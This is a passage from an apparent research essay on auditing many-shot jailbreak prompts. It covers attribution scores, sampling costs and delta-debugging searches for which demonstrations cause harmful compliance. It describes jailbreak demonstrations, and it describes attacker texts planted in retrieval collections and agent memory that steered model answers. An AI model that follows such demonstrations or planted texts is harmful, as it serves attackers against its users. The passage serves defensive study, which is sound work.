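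In rates, this is almost pure interaction, but the data cannot rule out that the two effects simply add in log-odds. If the true rate were 0.5% with either ingredient alone and 0.002% with neither, adding the effects in log-odds would give about 56%, close to the measured 54.3%. Liu and colleagues had 70 responses per condition, and at a true rate of 0.5%, most samples of that size contain no misaligned answers. The data for the fine-tuned GPT-4o cannot rule out a sum in log-odds either, because three of the four rates are at or near zero. An auditor would need far more responses to tell whether such ingredients interact on both scales or only in rates, although it is already clear that removing either one stops the behaviour.

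Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples, using a single set of financial examples. Misalignment fell from 40.6% with 2 examples to 7.8% with 64, while refusals became more common. Because they used only one set, the decline may be due to the particular examples or the length of the prompt rather than the count. If the count is responsible, adding an example must lower misalignment at some point, although the first two raised it. That reversal would appear in log-odds as well as in rates, so no single score could describe an example's effect in both short and long prompts.

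## Which audit procedure gives right answers at a bearable cost

Suppose a prompt with 128 demonstrations, some showing harmful compliance and others benign, has led a model to answer a harmful request. The auditor has to explain why the model answered and identify which demonstrations to remove. As before, the behaviour counts as stopped once compliance falls below 0.20.

Each view of additive scores suggests a different way to start. An auditor who trusts the scores fits a linear surrogate and deletes the demonstrations with the largest weights. One who distrusts them picks a question and measures compliance on the few prompts that answer it. A supporter of interaction scores fits a model that includes combinations of demonstrations and searches it by computer for a promising set to delete. All three should finish by deleting the set and running the model again, but they differ in how many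 responses they use before that test.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend measuring directly. Having proved that complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing, they show that an analyst who first states the question exactly can answer it by running the model enough times. In their example, the analyst wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$ or more, and knows that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. The analyst tries $n$ random changes and reports a sensitivity if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real sensitivity with a probability of at least

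$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90%. Ten features at once require roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

With demonstrations, the auditor has no range of values to search. But answering questions about combinations of demonstrations can still take an exponential number of runs, and estimating each compliance rate takes many responses.

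### What answers each question

The table takes the four questions from the opening section and lists the direct measurement for each.

| Question | What to measure | Compliance rates needed | What a score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would removing this demonstration stop the behaviour? | Compliance without it | 1 | A suggestion of which demonstration to try first |
| Would this demonstration cause the behaviour alone? | Compliance with only that demonstration, and with none | 2 | A suggestion of which to try first, if the scores come from heavily thinned prompts |
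| What is the smallest stopping set? | Compliance after deleting each candidate set | 1 per candidate | Candidates, and a guess at how many demonstrations to delete |
| How much did this group contribute? | Compliance with and without the group | 2 | Nothing, once the auditor has chosen the group |

Attribution scores can save the auditor from testing 128 demonstrations one by one, but they don't replace the test. Leave-one-out scores are the exception, because they already contain the first measurement.

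### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below combines ideas from several sources. Its main principle, from Bilodeau and colleagues, is to define the task and then evaluate the model repeatedly.

1. Fix the question and the outcome. The auditor writes down which requests count, what the classifier treats as compliance, how the model samples its responses, and the limit below which the behaviour counts as stopped.
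2. Measure compliance with all the demonstrations and with none. The difference is the effect that the demonstrations have to explain.
3. Use additive scores only to propose suspects.
4. Delete the suspects as a group, then run the suspects alone. As a control, delete an equally large group of other demonstrations from similar positions in the prompt.
5. Check the scores' predictions on unseen prompts that keep nearly all of the demonstrations, as well as on random halves.
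6. Vary the number and order of demonstrations of each kind, as Dai and Patel did with harmful and benign ones. This can reveal an effect of number or position that no individual score shows.
7. Search for interactions if the predictions fail.

For the third step, the auditor should spread the available responses over as many thinned prompts as possible. One response from each of 3,690 random halves gives more accurate weights than 20 from each of about 185, unless compliance is the same for every half. With one response per half, the standard error of each weight is at most about 0.016, so a demonstration that raises compliance by 0.30 will stand out clearly. But if the cause is spread over many examples, every weight may be too small to distinguish from noise.

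Sampling noise also limits the fit in the fifth step. Suppose the test prompts' true compliance rates have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the auditor estimates each rate from 20 responses. Sampling noise then adds more variance than the real differences do, and even a perfect prediction of the true rates would have an R² of only about 0.44. The auditor should calculate this ceiling before attributing a poor fit to interactions.

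If the fit is still poor, the auditor can start by testing for an interaction between two groups of suspect examples, A and B. The interaction is estimated from four rates, measured with the full prompt, without A, without B, and without both. With 738 responses for each rate, the standard error of the interaction is at most 0.037, so an interaction smaller than about 0.07 may go unnoticed. A full search with ProxySPEX takes thousands of prompts, so it makes sense only after these smaller tests.

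### Removing the suspects and running them alone

The auditor needs both tests because they answer different questions.

| Compliance after removing the suspects | Compliance with the suspects alone | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The suspects account for the behaviour |
| Low | Low | The suspects are necessary but need other demonstrations |
| High | High | The suspects are sufficient, but other demonstrations can replace them |
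| High | Low | The suspects are the wrong ones, or the cause is spread more widely |

The control helps with the first two rows. If removing other demonstrations lowers compliance just as much, the number of demonstrations may matter more than which ones they are.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, ran this pair of tests on passages that might help a model answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. For the top-scored passages $T$, they calculated

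$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{v(T) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus T)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}$$

where $v$ is the share of correct answers. They tested four scoring methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, and took the top one, two or three passages from each.

On Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, sufficiency was higher than necessity in all 24 combinations. ContextCite's top passage on Qwen3-32B recovered 57% of the benefit of the full context by itself, but removing it lost only 7%. An auditor who ran only the removal test would have dismissed that passage, and one who tested the passage only by itself would have overestimated the effect of removing it. Some redundancy was to be expected, because the researchers picked all six passages in each context for their relevance to the question. A prompt full of similar demonstrations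 may be redundant in the same way.

### When the model would have complied anyway

Trinh and colleagues mainly tested how scores change when the model has already learned the information in its context. They fine-tuned each model on the documents that supplied half of the passages, then scored the same contexts again. Fine-tuning shifted scores downwards for the three methods that measure changes in the probability of the response. Across all four methods, the overlap between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers adapted the methods to identify which passages came from the training documents, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

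They treat these low scores as a failure because the passages still support the answer. For an auditor who wants to know what to delete, a low score can be correct, since deleting the passage may change nothing. But it doesn't show that the passage has nothing to do with the answer. A demonstration of harmful compliance may also score near zero, either because it has no influence on any model or because this model would comply without it. The rate with no demonstrations, $v(\varnothing)$, helps the auditor tell these two cases apart.

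The auditor can also use the baseline to decide when to stop looking. In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues planted false texts in collections of documents that a model used to answer questions. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 68% of the time before the flagged texts were removed and 19% afterwards. It gave the same answer 17% of the time with no attack, so removing the flagged texts eliminated almost all of the attack's effect.

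If $v(\varnothing)$ is above the limit, as it was on average for Llama-3.1-8B in Dai and Patel's tests, deleting the whole prompt will not stop the behaviour. Deleting only the harmful demonstrations might work better in that model, because benign ones lowered compliance. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding a single safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially reduces the success of many-shot jailbreaks. Adding one demonstration may be simpler than finding dozens to delete, although it doesn't show which ones caused the problem.

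A high baseline also makes shares of the effect unreliable. Suppose compliance is 0.40 with all the demonstrations and 0.35 with none, and each estimate could be off by 0.05. The true difference could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. The formulas for sufficiency and necessity divide by this difference, so they can give almost any answer. The auditor should report the compliance rates instead.

### What the measurements cost

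Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size for a compliance rate, whatever the true rate is. If $\hat p$ is the share of compliant responses among $m$ independent samples, then

$$P\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

For an error of at most $t = 0.05$ with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives $m \ge \ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8$, so 738 responses are enough for one condition. Five conditions (all demonstrations, none, suspects removed, suspects alone and control group removed) take 3,690 responses. For 95% confidence that all five estimates are within 0.05 at once, each condition needs 1,060 responses, or 5,300 in total.

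These numbers are somewhat high because the inequality holds for every possible distribution. The usual normal approximation requires about 385 responses for each rate. Neither calculation accounts for classifier errors. If the classifier labels 3% of refusals as compliance, collecting more responses won't correct the error.

Clear results take far fewer samples. If the true compliance rate were 0.20 or higher, the chance of 14 refusals in a row would be at most 4.4%, so an auditor who sees 14 straight refusals can provisionally accept a deletion. But if the auditor tested 100 sets that each left compliance at exactly 0.20, about four would pass by chance. A set chosen from many therefore needs a new test with fresh responses.

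The table compares the costs for the prompt with 128 demonstrations.

| What the auditor measures | Different prompts | Responses, 20 per prompt | Responses, 738 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five conditions | 5 | 100 | 3,690 |
| All leave-one-out scores | 129 | 2,580 | 95,202 |
| A linear surrogate from 500 thinned prompts | 500 | 10,000 | 369,000 |
| Shapley values from 20 orders | 2,542 | 50,840 | 1,875,996 |
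| The full prompt and all single and pair deletions | 8,257 | 165,140 | 6,093,666 |

The last column overstates the number of responses needed for the surrogate, which doesn't require a precise rate for every thinned prompt. The five conditions also do less than the surrogate, because they only test a group of suspect examples that has already been found. A fairer total for a first pass is 7,380 responses, with 3,690 to find the suspects (one per thinned prompt) and 3,690 to test them.

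If every demonstration is 200 tokens long, the model processes at most 128,000 demonstration tokens for the five conditions, because it can process each prompt once and reuse that work for all 738 responses. For the 3,690 random halves, it processes about 47 million. Finding suspects may therefore take much more compute than testing them, even with the same number of responses.

Liaw and colleagues' method for estimating leave-one-out scores saves little computation at this length. They also point out that there is no agreed way to fade out part of a prompt gradually, and that some ways would lack the stability their guarantee requires.

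At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so one run shows whether it complies with a given prompt. Each condition then needs one response instead of 738, but the result holds only for that prompt's exact wording.

### Finding the smallest stopping set

To test whether deleting one set of demonstrations stops the behaviour, an auditor only has to measure one compliance rate. Showing that no smaller set would work is much harder. If the auditor has found a set of six that stops the behaviour, there are 264,566,400 sets of five to rule out. If deletions never raise compliance, ruling these out also rules out every smaller set, but there are still far too many to test.

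The difficulty is that many different groups of demonstrations can each be enough to keep the model complying. A stopping set must contain at least one demonstration from every such group. This is the hitting-set problem, which no known method solves quickly in general, even when all the groups are given.

The same reasoning sometimes provides a shortcut. Suppose the auditor finds three groups of demonstrations with no members in common, and each group keeps compliance high whatever else is in the prompt. Any stopping set must then include at least one member of each group, so a stopping set with three members is the smallest possible. But this lower bound can be far too low. If any 32 of the 128 demonstrations are enough to keep compliance high, the auditor can find at most four groups with no members in common, yet has to delete 97 demonstrations to stop compliance.

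Programmers use delta debugging for a similar search, to find which part of a long input causes a program to crash. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applies it to the examples in a prompt. The algorithm splits the input into parts and tests each part alone, then tests the input with each part removed. Whenever a smaller version still produces the behaviour, it continues from that version, and if none does, it splits the input more finely. It ends with a *1-minimal* input, meaning that deleting any single remaining piece would stop the behaviour.

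Alfageeh and colleagues had six open models turn programming requests into logical expressions. They could delete an average of 65% of the characters in the examples, and between 38% and 87% in individual runs, while the output stayed logically the same. They ran each successful reduction a second time and rejected it if the result differed. An auditor who works with compliance rates can do something similar by collecting more responses whenever a rate is too close to the limit.

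If the auditor ran the algorithm this way on a jailbreak prompt, it would find a small set of demonstrations that is enough for compliance. To find a stopping set, the auditor instead shrinks the set of deletions. For example, the auditor can delete all the harmful demonstrations, then restore groups of them as long as compliance stays below 0.20. If a single demonstration among 128 is responsible, the algorithm will find it in seven rounds of halving, with at most 14 tests. If the responsible demonstrations are scattered, the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of demonstrations.

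*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging on refusals in the opposite direction, looking for the shortest phrase that made a model refuse a harmless request, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. Replacing such phrases reduced unnecessary refusals on standard tests by 69% on average across six models. This shows that the search can work on refusals when the analyst sees only inputs and outputs, but finding one trigger word is easier than finding dozens of weak causes.

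Like the irreducible sets in the opening section, a 1-minimal stopping set isn't always the smallest. *SkillReducer* (2026), which uses delta debugging to shorten instructions for agents, notes that the algorithm assumes a monotone test. For stopping sets, the assumption is that once the behaviour stops, deleting more demonstrations never brings it back. Benign demonstrations can break this assumption, as they did in Llama, so the auditor may find a smaller stopping set by searching only among the harmful ones.

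### Grouping similar demonstrations

Grouping the demonstrations makes the search much smaller. Eight groups of 16 have 256 combinations, and the auditor can test them all with 20 responses per combination, or 5,120 in total. If demonstrations of one kind are interchangeable, only their number matters, and the auditor can find a threshold between 1 and 128 in seven tests by repeated halving. Comparing several random groups of the same size shows whether the demonstrations are interchangeable.

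It is better to group demonstrations by kind and similarity than by their position in the prompt. Suppose 12 demonstrations are nearly identical and any one of them is enough for compliance. If they are all in one group, deleting that group stops the behaviour. If they are spread over all eight groups, the auditor sees no effect until all eight are deleted.

Even a good grouping has risks. The group with the 12 near-copies also contains four other demonstrations, which the auditor would delete unnecessarily. If a group mixes harmful and benign demonstrations, their effects may cancel out. Once the auditor finds that a group matters, they should split it and test its parts.

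TracLLM searches by repeated splitting. To find $K$ texts among $n$ using Shapley values from $e$ sampled orders, it needs on the order of $K e \log n$ queries, compared with $e n$ for ordinary Shapley values. That is far fewer queries when only a few texts out of hundreds matter. This advantage disappears when the stopping set contains most of the prompt, because $K$ is then nearly as large as $n$.

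### Choosing whole sets instead of the highest scores

A related problem in AI safety tests whether good individual scores lead to good sets. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind *DDOR*) asked which jailbreak attacks are most useful for making a model safer. Their value function $v(S)$ is the safety of the model after developers build a defence from the attacks in $S$. Their method, A-MESS, chooses a set as a whole. One version repeatedly adds the attack that most improves the current set, and the other trains a model to predict $v(S)$ and uses its predictions to search for the best set.

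The comparison used 90 artificial value functions for 20 attacks, with $v$ calculated for every subset. The table shows how much of the gap between an average random set and the best possible set each method closed.

| Method | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 7 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effects alone | 53% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Highest leave-one-out scores | 36% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
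| Highest exact Shapley values | 61% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| A-MESS, adding one at a time | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| A-MESS, searching a trained model | 73% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

The Shapley values were exact, so estimation error can't explain why they did worse. They rank attacks by average usefulness, and two useful attacks may expose the same weakness. However, Zhou and colleagues built redundancy and reinforcement between pairs of attacks into these functions. The results show how much interactions of that size can worsen the performance of a method that ignores them, but not how large interactions are in real defences.

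The test on a real model was smaller, using Ministral-3-8B, ten types of attack and a defence that puts examples in the prompt without retraining. Both versions of A-MESS chose the same pair of attacks, which scored 0.85 for safety and helpfulness combined, against 0.64 for the best pair chosen by ranking. For sets of four, the scores were 0.94 and 0.86. The rankings used attack success, each attack's effect on its own and leave-one-out score, so this test doesn't show how Shapley values would have done.

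Zhou and colleagues wanted the best set of a fixed size, whereas an auditor wants the smallest set whose removal brings compliance below a limit. They also started with no attacks, where each addition tends to help. An auditor who starts with a full prompt and deletes one demonstration at a time may see no change for many steps. In the prompt where any 32 of 128 demonstrations are enough, the first 96 deletions have no effect, so a search that picks the deletion with the largest immediate effect has no basis for choosing among them.

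Rescoring after each deletion helps in less extreme cases. If three demonstrations are substitutes, deleting two of them gives the third a large leave-one-out score. *Most Influential Subset Selection* found rescoring more effective than fixed scores for choosing training data to remove. With 128 demonstrations, making ten deletions with rescoring requires measuring 1,235 compliance rates, or 24,700 responses at 20 per rate. Deleting whole groups will usually require fewer responses.

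### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have scored the individual demonstrations in a jailbreak prompt and then checked those scores by removing demonstrations. One of the few that come close is a test in the TracLLM paper, in which an agent that works with health records used 50 past experiences from its memory, three of them planted by an attacker. Removing the five experiences that TracLLM ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to 7% or less. These experiences resemble demonstrations, but there were only three strong causes to find. Wang and colleagues also removed only the experiences that TracLLM picked, so the test doesn't show whether simpler scores would have worked as well.

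*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) scores ten-word segments of jailbreak prompts and checks the scores by removing the highest-scoring 20% of segments. It reports faithfulness of 0.88 and 0.94 for two kinds of attack. However, the segment scores explain why a defence rejected the prompts, not why a model complied. Dai and Patel measured compliance with different mixes of demonstrations but did not score individual demonstrations.

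An experiment to settle the dispute could use the four open-weight models from Dai and Patel's study. GPT-OSS-20B hardly reacted to the demonstrations, so testing it would show how often each method flags demonstrations that had little effect. The demonstrations and requests could come from existing safety benchmarks. Some prompts could contain only harmful demonstrations, some a mix, and some could place the harmful ones last. The analysis should treat each request separately, because averaging over requests can hide thresholds.

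The experiment would need both short and long prompts. With eight demonstrations, researchers can measure all 256 subsets. Sampling 100 responses per subset takes 25,600 responses per prompt and gives each rate a standard error of at most 0.05. Researchers would then know the smallest stopping set, except in cases too close to the limit to call. All the methods could use the same stored responses, so adding another would take almost no extra computation.

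With 128 demonstrations, researchers can't measure every subset, but they can test each method's predictions. Every method would get the same budget, for instance 3,690 responses, to propose a stopping set and predict the effect of removing other groups. These groups should range from one demonstration to nearly all of them. The comparison should include leave-one-out scores, Shapley values, linear surrogates, pair scores, ProxySPEX and delta debugging, as well as two simple alternatives: deleting demonstrations at random and deleting all the harmful ones. Researchers would then test each proposal with 738 new responses.

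The main results would be error rates:

- how often a proposed set fails to stop the behaviour
- how many more demonstrations it deletes than the smallest stopping set anyone found
- how often the method is wrong about whether a group would cause the behaviour alone
- how far its predicted compliance rates are from the measured ones

Hoeffding's inequality implies that 185 prompts would be enough to estimate a method's failure rate to within 10 percentage points. For the short prompts, that means about 4.7 million responses per model, which takes a lot of compute but is possible with small open models.

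If linear surrogates found stopping sets as reliably as the other methods, and the sets were no larger, additive scores would be good enough for deciding what to delete. Clearly better results from ProxySPEX or pair scores would justify the extra work of scoring combinations. If delta debugging or deleting examples by kind did as well as any of the scores, auditors would have little reason to compute scores.
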